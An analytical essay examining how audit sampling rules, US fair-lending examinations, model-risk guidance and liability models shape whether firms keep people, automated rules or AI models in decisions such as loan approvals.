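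The total number of decisions barely affects the sample size. If checking a file costs 50 dollars, 59 files cost 2,950 dollars, which is about three dollars per decision for a bank that makes 1,000 loans and three cents for a bank that makes 100,000. At high volume, the cost of testing people is a weak reason to remove them. The cost of keeping records does grow with volume, because the bank doesn't know which files the auditor will pick and needs usable records for all of them.

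The formula treats each case as a separate chance of failure, so it doesn't fit a conventional program. Software that wrongly accepts one duplicate invoice will accept every other duplicate of the same kind. An auditor can therefore test for all of them by trying to enter one, provided that nobody changes the program.

### When a person acts on a computer's report

The 2004 standard included worked examples of how much to test. The PCAOB has since replaced that standard, so the examples no longer apply, but they show the reasoning in more detail than AS 2201 does. Under the 2004 standard, auditors were to test manual controls more extensively than automated ones, and testing a single operation of an automated control might be enough. The SEC's *Additional Performance Requirements and Directions; Extent-of-Testing Examples*, an appendix to the standard, applied this approach to an imaginary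 company.

| Control | Who performs it | What the auditor tested |
|---|---|---|
| Posting customers' payments to their accounts | Program | One item |
| Resolving payments the program could not post | Employee, daily | 25 daily reports |
| Reconciling customer accounts with the main ledger | Employee, monthly | Two months |
| Matching invoices to orders and deliveries | Clerk, for each payment | 25 payments |
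| Matching invoices to orders and deliveries | Program | One attempt per rule |
| Resolving the items the program could not match | Employee, weekly | Five weekly reports |

The two invoice examples compare a person and a program at the same task. For the clerk, the auditor selected 25 payments and redid the matching. For the program, the auditor tried to break each rule once, by recording a delivery that nobody had ordered, entering an invoice twice, exceeding the price tolerance and paying an unknown supplier. The software blocked every attempt. The "test of one" was really several tests, and before running them the auditor had compared the program files' dates with the date of installation and tested the company's controls over changes and access. But one set of such general IT controls can support many automated controls, which spreads the cost of testing them.

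A program and an employee share the work of processing the customer payments. The program posts each payment to an account and lists those it can't place, and the employee works through the list. On the day the auditor watched, one customer had paid less than the invoiced amount. The employee called a salesperson and learned that the customer had a discount missing from the invoice. This is collaboration in the same sense as the loan officer asking the plumber about a bad year, and the auditor can't tell from testing the program whether the employee will make such a call.

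The auditor has to test both the program and the employee because each depends on the other. An employee can't catch a payment that the program leaves off the list, and errors on a complete list remain if nobody acts on them. KPMG's *From Theory to Practice* (2026), the accounting firm's presentation on which systems to include in these audits, warns of a "manual control trap". Companies used to argue that a system needed no testing if a person reviewed its reports. Auditors now often insist on testing the system too, unless the person checks its figures against independent originals such as paper invoices, which is increasingly rare.

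This supports the claim's second link, that shared work costs more to document than automated work. Suppose a control has five programmed rules and a person who reviews the results, and the auditor tests a sample of 59 reviews each year. Over three years, the shared control needs five tests of the program and 177 of the person. Without the person, it needs five tests in the first year and then only evidence that nothing has changed. This comparison understates the testing that full automation needs, because the person handled cases that the rules didn't cover. A program that handles those cases too needs more rules, and the auditor has to test each one.

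The table also shows that a company can reduce the cost without removing anyone, by grouping exceptions into batches so that its auditor has fewer reports to sample. The auditor tested 25 reports from the employee who handled exceptions daily but only five from the one who handled them weekly, though each weekly report may take longer to check.

By the formula, a sample of 25 with no errors gives only about 72% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. The auditor in the examples also relied on interviews and observation, and in the clerk's case on earlier tests of company-wide controls.

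### What a signature is worth to an auditor

The clerk in the invoice example initialled each invoice after matching it. The auditor did not accept the initials as sufficient evidence of a careful check and redid the matching. AS 2201 also requires the auditor to find out whether the person has the authority and competence to perform the control. Auditing a nominal reviewer this way takes as long as auditing someone who does the work properly, which counts against the rival claim that rules reward a person who only signs.

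A nominal reviewer could still pass the audit, because redoing a sample of decisions exposes carelessness only if the sample contains an error the reviewer missed. Suppose 20 decisions in 1,000 are wrong, as in the worked loan example, and the reviewer signs every decision unread. A random sample of 25 has a 60% chance of containing no wrong decisions, and a sample of 59 has a 30% chance. If the sample contains none, the auditor would agree with every signature and could conclude that the review works.

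Auditors can also miss problems on the software side. KPMG describes an audit of a life sciences company in which the auditors wanted to show that nobody had made unauthorised changes to the workflow for journal entries. They inspected logs of the IT staff's actions, but the logs did not cover the company's controller, who could also change the settings. This kind of gap would undermine benchmarking, which depends on showing that nothing has changed.

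### Whether the saving extends to AI

The rules on reuse suit software that follows fixed instructions. COSO is a group sponsored by five accounting and finance associations, and its framework was the basis for the 2004 standard. Its earlier guidance on automation dealt with bots that follow set rules. Generative AI's output is probabilistic and can be wrong while sounding confident, so COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) advises companies to treat that output as claims to validate.

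Many such systems would fail the conditions in AS 2201. The auditor must show that the control hasn't changed, but COSO notes that models, prompts and the data they look up can all change frequently. The control should also correspond to a defined program, but an AI control may consist of a model, a prompt, a threshold and a database connection, and a change to any of them can alter the result. Purchased software is a good candidate for benchmarking when it is very unlikely to change, which rules out AI models that vendors host and keep updating.

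A bank could meet more of the conditions by keeping one version of a conventional scoring model and one cut-off, so that the auditor could confirm that nothing had changed since the baseline. But passing the baseline test would be less convincing than it was for the invoice program, which had a handful of rules that the auditor could try one by one. A scoring model weighs many inputs together, so a sensible score for one applicant is weak evidence that the next applicant's score will be sensible.

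A frozen model can also become outdated. If the bank built it on borrowers from a period of low interest rates, it may predict badly when rates rise, much as the control for positive amounts failed once credits appeared.

A single test reveals little about how reliably an AI model will complete a series of tasks. In *The Last Human Gate*, Canale (2026) created 300 imaginary company projects that each had to pass a series of reviews, such as security, legal and procurement. A review counted as a success only if the decision, findings, evidence and authorisation all met fixed criteria. A conventional program given the rules and the facts passed all 1,700 reviews. Three AI models passed 95%, 83% and 74% of the reviews, but they passed the whole series for only 77%, 42% and 25% of projects.

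The best of these models fails one review in 20, so it would pass a test of one item 95% of the time but get through 59 items without a failure only about 5% of the time. The comparison favours the conventional program, which received the rules and facts in a form it could execute directly, and none of the three models was among the strongest available in late 2026. A better model would fail less often, but an auditor would need a larger sample to show this.

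AI is still faster to test than a person. A bank can run a model on 299 old applications in minutes, while a loan officer would need days. The main expense is establishing the right answer for each application, and the bank can reuse those answers when the vendor updates the model. COSO also suggests having independent models check one another, although this helps little if the models share the same faults.

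Auditors need to check the inputs too. KPMG describes an audit of a bank that valued home loans with a model. The auditors tested whether the data had reached the model correctly, but left out several critical fields, including overdue interest and the remaining term of the loan. Auditors would face a similar problem if a person collected those fields by hand, so removing the loan officer doesn't remove this part of the audit.

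Canale proposes a different division of work, in which AI agents read documents and gather facts and conventional software applies the rules wherever the organisation can state them exactly. In lending, an AI model could extract the plumber's income from a set of accounts, and a simple program could compare it with the bank's limit. The auditor could benchmark the comparison but would have to sample the extraction. The saving in AS 2201 therefore favours fixed rules over judgement, whether a person's or an AI model's, so a bank that wanted the cheapest audit might use less of both.

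### What regulators have said about AI

Paragraphs B28 to B33 have no separate rules for AI, so an auditor has to apply the general conditions. Amendments to AS 2201 that take effect on 15 December 2026 change one paragraph on planning and add another elsewhere, but do not change the rules on reuse. The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024) sets out changes to two related standards, on audit evidence and on responses to risk, for fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. The changes emphasise controls over IT but mainly concern auditors' own use of data analysis, and the PCAOB stated that they do not address matters specific to AI.

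Christina Ho, a member of the PCAOB, acknowledged in November 2025 that the board had fallen behind on technology. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025) reported that she wanted clear guidance for audit firms on how to validate and document the AI they use. In 2026 the PCAOB asked for public comment on its priorities, but CalCPA, the California accountants' professional body, wrote that AI tools in auditing were still largely subject to older standards. Guidance on how auditors use AI would not necessarily settle how they should test a client's AI.

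AI may become part of a control without anyone deciding to add it. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), which represents US audit firms, warned in August that companies risk having "invisible AI" in the everyday software behind their accounts. An update that adds an AI feature to a matching program could make a control that relies on it ineligible for benchmarking. If the company doesn't notice, the auditor may keep relying on the old test.

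### From audit effort to the choice of who does the work

Testing a smaller sample doesn't always make an audit cheaper. In *The Pricing of Audit Services* (1980), Dan Simunic modelled an auditor's costs as the cost of the work plus the losses the auditor expects to bear if something goes wrong later. An auditor who saves time by testing less may therefore charge more for the remaining risk.

Some invented figures show how this could affect AI. Suppose an hour of audit work costs 200 dollars. A shared control takes 30 hours to test and leaves the auditor with an expected loss of 500 dollars, for a total of 6,500. A simple program takes five hours and leaves the same expected loss, for a total of 1,500. An AI model takes ten hours, but the auditor sees a 1% chance of missing a fault that would cost the audit firm a million dollars. That adds an expected loss of 10,000 dollars, for a total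 of 12,000, almost twice as much as for the shared control. Large losses are more plausible with automation because, as COSO notes, it can repeat a small error at scale.

Audit firms recommend automation partly to save on testing. KPMG's presentation compares manual and mostly automated controls over changes to a company's software. The auditor needs dozens of samples for each manual control, while mostly automated controls take less time both to perform and to test. As the claim predicts, KPMG explicitly gives the effort of gathering evidence as a reason to change how the work is done. But KPMG advises companies on such projects, so it has an interest in recommending them, and the presentation doesn't show how many companies followed its advice.

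Companies may also be able to automate the record of a decision while leaving the decision to people. They regularly review which employees have access to which systems, and auditors often find these reviews inadequate. KPMG suggests two remedies. One is a checklist on which reviewers confirm each step they took, to discourage rubber-stamping. The other, which it presents as the more strategic option, is a platform that collects the list of users, enforces deadlines and prevents people from approving their own access. Managers still decide who should have access.

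Full automation can also create new human work. In a simple calculation by Canale, people still handle 20% of cases, which used to take twice as long as the average case and so accounted for 40% of the original hours. If each now takes 50% longer, they consume 60% of the original hours, not counting the time needed to check the automated cases, correct errors and maintain the system. In one of Canale's invented scenarios, the human work needed rises from the equivalent of 140 full-time staff to 169.

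Whether automation saves work also depends on volume. In another of Canale's examples, a team handles five reviews of a certain type each month, and the automated system needs 66 hours of human support a month. Total human work rises from 120 hours to 174. With 95 reviews a month and the same support, automation reduces the work by 7%. So the fixed support hours are hardest to recover in small operations, where sampling a person also costs the most per decision.

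## How lending rules treat automated scores and human overrides

Lending offers a closer test of the claim than accounting controls do, because American bank supervisors have spent decades examining decisions that people and scoring systems make together. Typically, the system recommends approving applicants whose credit score reaches the lender's cutoff and refusing the rest, and a loan officer can override the recommendation.

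The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, defines two kinds of override in its examination handbook *Fair Lending* (2023). A low-side override approves an applicant who missed the required score or another fixed criterion. A high-side override refuses an applicant who met them all. If the cutoff is 620 and the plumber scores 600, an officer who approves the loan because of the hospital stay makes a low-side override. If the officer instead corrects the income figure and the new score is 625, there is no override, even though the officer's correction changed the outcome.

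### Two categories in Regulation B

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and age. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now administers, puts the Act into practice and divides methods of judging applicants into two categories. According to the Federal Reserve (2010), a scoring system counts as validated if it meets four conditions:

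- Its developers used data on creditworthy and noncreditworthy applicants from a reasonable period.
- Its purpose is to measure credit risk for legitimate business reasons, such as reducing bad debts.
- Its developers built and validated it with accepted statistical methods.
- The lender revalidates it periodically.

Regulation B classes everything else as a judgmental system, including a loan officer's opinion and even a fully automated model that fails one of the four conditions.

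A validated system may use age to predict risk, as long as age doesn't count against applicants aged 62 or over. BankersOnline's *Credit Scoring Systems Under Reg B* explains that the validated category has no other purpose, so a lender that ignores age gains nothing from it. Any bias toward automation must come from how examiners check for discrimination.

### Which files an examiner compares

Disparate treatment means treating similar applicants differently because of race or another prohibited ground. An unexplained difference in treatment can be enough for examiners to find it, even without proof of prejudice.

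In 2009, five federal agencies issued the *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures*, which list warning signs of discrimination in loan approvals. These include vague or unduly subjective criteria, unclear guidance on exceptions, poorly documented reasons for overrides, and a relatively high rate of overrides. The procedures set no limit on that rate, but BankersOnline, a trade site, once told lenders that examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency were informally using 10%. Careful review can stay well below that figure. The collaborating officer in the worked loan example prevented eight errors in 1,000 decisions, and even if that took several times as many overrides, the rate would be well under 10%.

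Once examiners have chosen a loan product and the groups to compare, they ask for the bank's records of overrides and put all of them into the first sample. They choose other files at random or because the applicant was close to the line between approval and denial, so a routine refusal may never be sampled. A bank can't safely avoid this scrutiny by not recording overrides, because examiners treat missing documentation as a warning sign.

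The table sets out the comparisons. The protected group is applicants who share the characteristic the examiner is concerned about, and the comparison group is applicants who don't.

| File | What the examiner compares it with | What would settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal by score alone | Applicants just above the cutoff | The scores differ, and staff handled both files alike before scoring |
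| Low-side override for someone in the comparison group | Refused applicants in the protected group with equal or better scores | The reason for the approval did not apply to them |
| High-side override against someone in the protected group | Approved applicants in the comparison group with equal or worse scores | The reason for the refusal did not apply to them |

Suppose the system rejects an applicant who scores 615 and approves one who scores 625. Under the OCC handbook, the two are not "similarly situated" if the score is the only basis for the decision, staff treated them alike before scoring, and the bank's use of the system is lawful. The difference in scores then explains the difference in outcome, and there is no disparate treatment.

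Suppose the officer approves the plumber at 600. The examiner looks at every refused applicant from the protected group who scored between 600 and 619 and checks whether any also had a temporary loss of income. If the bank refused four such applicants at each score, the examiner has 80 files to review, compared with 20 if the override had been at 615. If two of the 80 applicants had also been ill, the bank must explain why it did not make the same allowance for them. The officer's note about the hospital stay justifies the plumber's loan, but the examiner can also use it as the standard for judging the other files.

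Examiners still review how staff treat applicants when scoring is automated, if staff help applicants before they are scored. Under the OCC handbook, examiners compare 50 refused applicants from the protected group just below the cutoff with 50 approved applicants from the comparison group just above it. They check whether staff described the applicants' qualifications consistently and offered the same help.

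In an example from the 2009 procedures, a lender discusses a bad credit report with a white couple, finds that a court had cancelled the judgment against them, and makes the loan. It refuses a minority couple with a similar problem without discussing their report. Lenders do not have to give such help, but they must not discriminate if they do. The safest course for a bank is to help everyone in that position or nobody, and helping nobody is cheaper.

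One law firm's advice shows how lenders may respond. Howard & Howard's *Fair Lending Risk in One Word* discusses a case in which car dealers could mark up the interest rates on loans financed by Honda, and non-white borrowers paid an average of more than $250 extra over the life of each loan. It advises lenders to remove the word "discretion" from all their lending policies and to test files regularly to make sure loan officers aren't exercising discretion. It also advises them to document and monitor exceptions, so it does not assume that every decision will follow the score.

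### Reasons for refusal and the cost of checking models

Some duties are stricter when a lender uses an automated score than when a person makes the judgment. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or explain how to get them, and saying that the score was too low isn't enough. The official commentary on Regulation B, as quoted in Asurity's *Credit Algorithms, Disparate Impact, and The Search For Less Discriminatory Alternatives*, requires a lender that relies on a score to name factors the system actually scored, including all the principal ones.

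A lender that uses a simple points table can see where an applicant lost the most points. If its model combines hundreds of inputs, the lender needs a method for deciding which of them mattered most, and two reasonable methods may give different answers. Examiners therefore ask how the bank selects the reasons it gives applicants. The lender must name those factors even if the applicant can't see how they relate to credit risk, but it doesn't have to explain the connection.

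Under the commentary in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), if an applicant fails the automated score, the lender's reasons for refusal must come from the score. If the applicant passes and an officer then refuses, they must come from what the officer reviewed. The lender therefore has to know which stage produced the refusal, which is much easier than working out how much the person and the system each contributed. This only works when the two act one after the other. If an officer keeps changing the inputs and rerunning the score, it is harder to tell which stage produced the refusal.

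Banks also have to check that their models work. From 2011, federal guidance on model risk called for people independent of the developers to validate models, and for banks to monitor them afterward. Model risk is the danger of losses from wrong or misused models. Banks were also expected to track overrides and to treat a high rate as a sign that the model might need rebuilding. Validation takes specialist staff, and its cost is largely fixed, so lenders that make few loans pay the most per loan.

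A bank that shows a model's score to a loan officer still has to validate the model, and it avoids that expense only if it stops using the model altogether. The expense is therefore a reason to prefer purely human decisions to both automation and collaboration, but it gives the bank little reason to choose one of those over the other.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The federal agencies have since relaxed both sets of rules. On 17 April 2026 they replaced the 2011 guidance on models and withdrew *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), the OCC's guidance on examining credit scoring, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The 1997 guidance had listed better compliance with fair lending law among the uses of scoring.

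The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the FDIC as saying that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism." KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that criticism can still follow if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI models, including generative AI and agents. For now, the change makes it easier for banks to use a model, with or without a loan officer.

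The changes to discrimination law have a more uneven effect. Disparate impact is a second form of discrimination, in which a neutral policy disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient business justification. A cutoff that the bank applies identically to everyone can have a disparate impact, so disparate impact claims were the main way to challenge an automated refusal when nobody had treated applicants differently.

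In April 2025 an executive order directed federal agencies to stop using disparate impact. Under the OCC's *Bulletin 2025-16* (2025), examiners no longer look for it but still look for disparate treatment. The FDIC made the same change that August, according to OBA's *Disparate impact deleted from FDIC exam manual* (2025). The CFPB then removed disparate impact from Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

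In principle, this change favours automation, because it removes a federal risk from using a score consistently but leaves in place the comparisons that make overrides risky. Lenders that give their staff discretion also benefit, since agencies had used disparate impact to challenge dealers' mark-ups too.

Federal supervisors may also be reviewing fewer overrides. The CFPB supervises banks with more than $10 billion in assets for compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the agency now concentrates on direct evidence of intentional discrimination. A comparison of override files is indirect evidence. Cooley's *OCC to Halt Fair Lending Exams* reports that the OCC deferred all its fair lending examinations until the end of January 2026. A bank that expects no examination has little reason to change who makes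 its decisions.

Lenders can't count on this lasting. LexBlog's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that disparate impact still applies to mortgages under the Fair Housing Act and state laws are unaffected. The federal change matters most for credit cards, car loans and some small-business lending, which would include the loan for the plumber's van.

New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). In October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group sued over the CFPB's rule, which rolls back fair lending protections (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

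### Fannie Mae's relief for data checked by machine

Fannie Mae, a company chartered by Congress that buys mortgages from lenders, reduces a lender's liability when a machine does the checking. A lender that sells it a loan makes promises about the loan, called representations and warranties, such as that the borrower's stated income is accurate. If a promise is false, Fannie Mae can make the lender buy the loan back.

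In 2016 Fannie Mae introduced Day 1 Certainty, which lets lenders use its automated system, Desktop Underwriter, to check a borrower's income, employment or assets against outside data. If the system validates an item and the lender meets the other conditions, Fannie Mae gives up its right to enforce the lender's promise about that item. A lender whose employee checks pay slips by hand, however carefully, gets no such relief.

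Suppose a lender expects wrong income figures to cost it an average of 100 dollars per loan in buybacks. If the loan buyer waives this liability when a machine checks income, the waiver is worth up to 100 dollars a loan. The lender then has a reason to move the check from a person to the machine even if both are equally accurate. This is close to the predicted bias toward automation, except that the incentive comes from the buyer's contract rather than a duty to keep records.

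The relief covers individual facts, such as income, and the lender is still responsible for the rest of the loan. The lender gets the same relief on income whether software or an underwriter makes the remaining judgements. The programme therefore encourages lenders to automate verification, and could leave underwriters more time for cases that need judgement.

### What discretion adds and costs

Whether losing overrides matters depends on how good they are. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2020) studied a car lender that randomly assigned 140,000 applications to human or automated underwriting. The automated loans earned 10.2% more profit each and had 6.8% fewer defaults. If 10% of the loans approved by people defaulted, about 9.3% of those approved by the machine would.

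The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that people did about as well as the machine on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones, where one might expect judgement to help most. The gap was also wider at thresholds where underwriters' interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's. A profit difference of this size would push lenders toward automation even without a documentation duty. But the experiment compared two separate ways of underwriting, so it doesn't show what a person could add to the machine's recommendation.

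Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) tested that more directly in *Machine plus man*. The lenders in their experiment were businesses deciding how much credit to give their customers, and they already used an outside company's credit model. The researchers worked with that company to add a slider that let lenders build their own judgement into the score, and gave it to a randomly chosen half of the lenders. According to Sutherland's (2021) summary in *Technology is changing lending*, the slider led lenders to depart from the recommended credit limits, and larger falls in late payment and bigger orders followed.

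The system can also record the size and direction of each adjustment, because adjustments pass through the scoring platform. But lenders chose when to use the slider, and were probably more likely to use it when they had information that the model lacked, so the result supports allowing adjustments more than requiring them.

At a Chinese company that lends to small businesses, loan officers made the decisions from 2016 to 2020, and AI made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, officers have decided with the help of AI recommendations, according to the slides for *The Value of Man in AI and Man*. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that the officers added more profit when decisions used more "soft" information, the kind that is hard to reduce to numbers. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the company's. The hospital stay is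 soft information, and examiners find that kind of reason the hardest to compare across files.

### Which human involvement the rules discourage

American lending rules make individual discretion hard to defend, and harder the less the bank can explain the decision. Under the 2009 procedures, examiners should be sceptical of a "gut feeling" about an applicant unless the bank can point to a specific fact behind it. They can more readily accept opposite decisions on close cases if the applicants had different strengths and weaknesses. If a mortgage lender's previous examinations went well, examiners can give a product less attention provided that, among other conditions, the lender allows no discretion over its prices and terms.

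Written rules for using judgement reduce the burden. Under the OCC handbook, a manual comparison of files is probably enough when volumes are modest, guidelines are straightforward and staff document their decisions well. Otherwise, examiners may use statistical modelling. The bank could require officers to request earlier years' accounts from every applicant who had one unusually bad year, and to record what they find. The plumber would still get a hearing, and so would the next applicant who had been ill. A duty to treat people consistently can therefore improve collaboration, although it leaves less room for cases nobody foresaw.

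A reviewer who signs every recommendation unread creates no overrides for examiners to compare, so in this respect nominal review is as safe for the bank as full automation. Fear of examiners therefore gives a bank a reason to stop its officers from changing outcomes, but not to dismiss them. Dismissing them would save their pay, but the bank could make that saving with or without an examination.

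The evidence from lending therefore supports the claim's second link for unstructured overrides and selective help, but there is much less evidence on whether lenders automate in response. None of these studies measured how examinations affect a lender's choice between human and automated decisions. Khoei found that some American car lenders automate a large share of their decisions while others still depend mainly on people. They all operate under the same federal lending laws, so the burden of defending an override can't be the only reason for their choice.

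## How liability rules change the deployer's choice

A liability rule that shifts part of the cost of errors from the deployer to someone else can outweigh any difference in record-keeping costs. In the worked loan example, errors cost between $12,000 and $20,000 per 1,000 decisions, while record-keeping cost at most $4,000. Legal scholars disagree about whether liability will lead deployers to remove people from decisions or to keep them there to take the blame.

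### Care that a court can see

The standard economic model of accidents begins with one party who can prevent harm. Let *x* be what that party spends on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident, and *H* the harm if one happens. The total cost to society is

*x* + *p*(*x*)·*H*.

Spending more on care is worthwhile until the last dollar reduces expected harm by one dollar. Under strict liability, the party pays *H* after every accident, so its costs match society's and it chooses the right amount of care. The court only has to establish who caused the harm and how large it was. A negligence rule can lead to the same amount of care, because a party that meets the legal standard pays nothing. But the court must work out how much care was right and whether the party took it. A careful party also pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it may do too much of the risky activity.

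A bank that builds its own scoring system and lets it decide alone is close to this one-sided case. Strict liability would suit that arrangement well, since nobody else's care affects the result. If the bank buys the system from a provider instead, the number of errors depends on the care both companies take, with or without a loan officer.

Suppose 1,000 decisions produce 20 errors that cost 1,000 dollars each. The provider can prevent five of them with testing, and the bank can prevent another five with careful review. Each precaution costs 3,000 dollars and prevents 5,000 dollars of harm, so both are worth taking. But if the law splits the harm equally, each company would save itself only 2,500 dollars by spending 3,000, so neither takes its precaution. Holmström found the same problem in teams.

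A court can solve this problem if it can observe whether one of the parties took care. Suppose the provider pays for all the harm if it skipped the testing, and the bank pays otherwise. The provider tests, because it would otherwise owe at least 15,000 dollars. The bank then pays for every remaining error, so it spends 3,000 dollars on review to reduce its liability by 5,000. The court has to examine the testing but not the review. It could instead set a standard for the review and make the provider pay for any harm that remains when the bank meets that standard.

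When the care of three parties matters, the court has to observe the care of two of them. The third party here is the reviewer. Employers are generally liable for harm their employees negligently cause at work, so a bank usually deals with a loan officer's carelessness through supervision and pay. A doctor, however, may face a claim personally.

The model weakens one part of the claim about auditability, because shared work is expensive to defend mainly under negligence, where the deployer's care is the issue. A deployer that must pay for every remaining error gains nothing in court by proving that its reviewer was careful. It can pay for as much review as is worthwhile without documenting the reviewer's reasoning, unless a supervisor requires the records for another purpose.

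### A user who can check the prediction

*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to AI that advises a person. In its model, a policymaker first sets the share *α* of any harm that the user must pay for, and the AI's manufacturer pays the rest. The manufacturer then chooses the AI's accuracy and price. The user decides whether to buy it, sees its prediction, and chooses how much effort to put into judgement before acting.

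The AI and the user supply different information. In the medical version, the AI predicts whether a patient has cancer, and the physician may learn, through effort, whether the patient would benefit from intensive treatment. If the AI predicts cancer, the physician treats the patient unless they have learned that treatment would be useless. Treating a patient who doesn't have cancer causes harm *c*. The physician's effort can therefore prevent harm from a false prediction, even though it doesn't test the prediction.

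Let *q* be the probability that the AI is right, *v* the probability that a patient with cancer would benefit, and *e* the probability that the physician's effort reveals the answer. After a prediction of cancer, the expected harm is

(1 − *q*)·(1 − (1 − *v*)·*e*)·*c*.

Extra effort therefore reduces expected harm at the rate (1 − *q*)(1 − *v*)*c*. The physician counts only the share *α* of that benefit and calculates it from their own estimate of the AI's accuracy, which may be higher than *q*.

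In an invented example, the harm is 100,000 dollars, the AI's accuracy is 90%, the chance of benefit is 50%, and effort *e* costs 5,000*e*² dollars. The best effort gives the physician a 50% chance of learning the answer. A physician who bears all the liability and knows the AI's true accuracy chooses that level of effort, while one who believes the AI is 96% accurate chooses a level that gives a 20% chance. If the manufacturer takes half the liability, these chances fall to 25% for the well-informed physician and 10% for the overconfident one. If the manufacturer takes all of it, neither physician makes any effort, so the review is nominal even though the physician still formally decides.

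Obidzinski and Oytana find that the user, a physician, should bear all the liability when there is no automation bias. The physician then puts in the right amount of effort, and would pay more for a more accurate AI because it reduces the harm they expect to pay for. The manufacturer recovers its spending on accuracy through the price, so it also invests the right amount.

Under that arrangement, automation bias leads the user to make too little effort and the manufacturer to invest in what impresses users instead of what prevents harm. The manufacturer spends too much on accuracy if users' confidence rises faster than the AI's real accuracy, and too little if their confidence rises more slowly.

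Moving some liability to the manufacturer can help, but only under certain conditions. It directly reduces users' effort, which was already too low. If the manufacturer was overspending, however, the change also leads it to build a somewhat less accurate AI, and users then make more effort because they trust it less. The total cost falls if the benefits of this adjustment outweigh the direct loss of effort. If the manufacturer was spending too little, the total cost could rise or fall. The model therefore gives no general percentage for dividing liability.

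Obidzinski and Oytana were more optimistic about negligence in an earlier version of the model. *Advisory algorithms and liability rules* (2022) found that holding the manufacturer to a minimum quality for its AI would generally produce the best result. By 2025 they put more weight on the obstacles. A court may not know what accuracy to require or how much the manufacturer invested, and a minimum standard can't correct overspending. In both versions, only the user can observe their own effort, so a court can't hold them to a standard of care.

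Liability also affects whether people buy the AI. In the 2025 model, a user who works without it bears all the harm, so users pay for the AI partly to shift liability to the manufacturer. The larger the manufacturer's share of liability, the more the AI is worth to them.

### Experts who check generative AI, and experts who only seem to

The result that users should bear all the liability depends on whether they can see, at least roughly, how accurate the AI is. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) assumes that they can't, because buyers know how good the technology is in general but not how much a particular developer has spent improving it.

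In this model, an expert, such as a lawyer or an architect, chooses between a safe action and a risky one that may harm someone else. The expert can ask an AI for advice and can pay to check it. The advice is right if the AI is reliable and no better than a coin toss if it has hallucinated. Checking never raises a false alarm but misses some hallucinations. The expert's reputation also suffers if the risky action causes harm, whoever pays for it.

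De Chiara and colleagues illustrate the model with a risky action that is worth 4 units to the expert. In 30% of cases it causes 20 units of harm to someone else and 4 units of damage to the expert's reputation. A check costs 0.2 units and catches 80% of hallucinations. By their formulas, an expert who must pay for the harm behaves as follows:

- If the AI is reliable less than about 14% of the time, the expert takes the safe action whatever the AI advises.
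- If it is reliable between 14% and 89% of the time, the expert checks any advice to take the risky action.
- Above 89%, the expert follows the advice unchecked.

These are the right choices for society as well. But the developer has no reason to improve the AI, because buyers can't see the improvement and so won't pay for it. If the developer pays for the harm instead, it invests in accuracy, but with these numbers the expert never checks.

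Making the expert liable is better only when it leads to worthwhile checking. De Chiara and colleagues find that once the technology is good enough, the developer should be liable instead, because checking adds too little to make up for the lost investment. The best liability rule may change as AI improves, and people would then check less for reasons unrelated to record-keeping.

The paper also examines a third rule, under which the expert is liable unless they checked the advice, in which case the developer pays. Whether this rule encourages useful review depends on what the expert can prove. Suppose a court can verify that the expert ran a check but not what the check found. With the same numbers, the expert checks whenever the AI is less than about 95% reliable, then takes the risky action even if the check showed that the advice was worthless. Taking the risky action after such a result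 gains the expert, who risks only their reputation, 2.8 units on average, but it leaves everyone together 3.2 units worse off.

This is the clearest formal support for the rival claim that rules reward a person who only signs. The expert goes to the effort of a real check, can prove it took place, and ignores the result. Under this rule, an approval log would be enough to shift liability. If the record also showed what the check found, the expert could no longer shift liability after finding a hallucination, and would choose the safe action.

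De Chiara and colleagues find that if buyers could see how accurate the AI was, making the expert liable would lead to both the right investment by the developer and the right amount of checking. Requiring documentation that gives buyers reliable accuracy figures would therefore strengthen the case for a rule that keeps people checking.

### When the machine sets the standard of care

*When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) makes the best-known argument that liability could remove people from decisions. American malpractice law requires a doctor to show the skill of a reasonably competent doctor in the same position. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argue that once an AI system is demonstrably better at a type of diagnosis, not using it will fall below that standard. A hospital that relies on its own specialists would then be taking the greater legal risk.

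This first step only requires doctors to consult the machine. The second applies when a doctor overrides it. If the patient then suffers, the patient's lawyer can point out that the machine has the better record. Froomkin and colleagues expect malpractice insurers to be "loath to permit such decisions."

Suppose a doctor has good reason to think there is a 60% chance that the machine is wrong about a patient. If the doctor follows the machine, there is a 60% chance of harm, but the patient might win only one case in ten, because the doctor did what the standard called for. That is a 6% chance of having to pay. If the doctor overrides the machine, the chance of harm falls to 40%, but the patient might win half of those cases, so the chance of having to pay is 20%. These odds are invented, but they show how a doctor can face more legal risk by choosing what is better for the patient.

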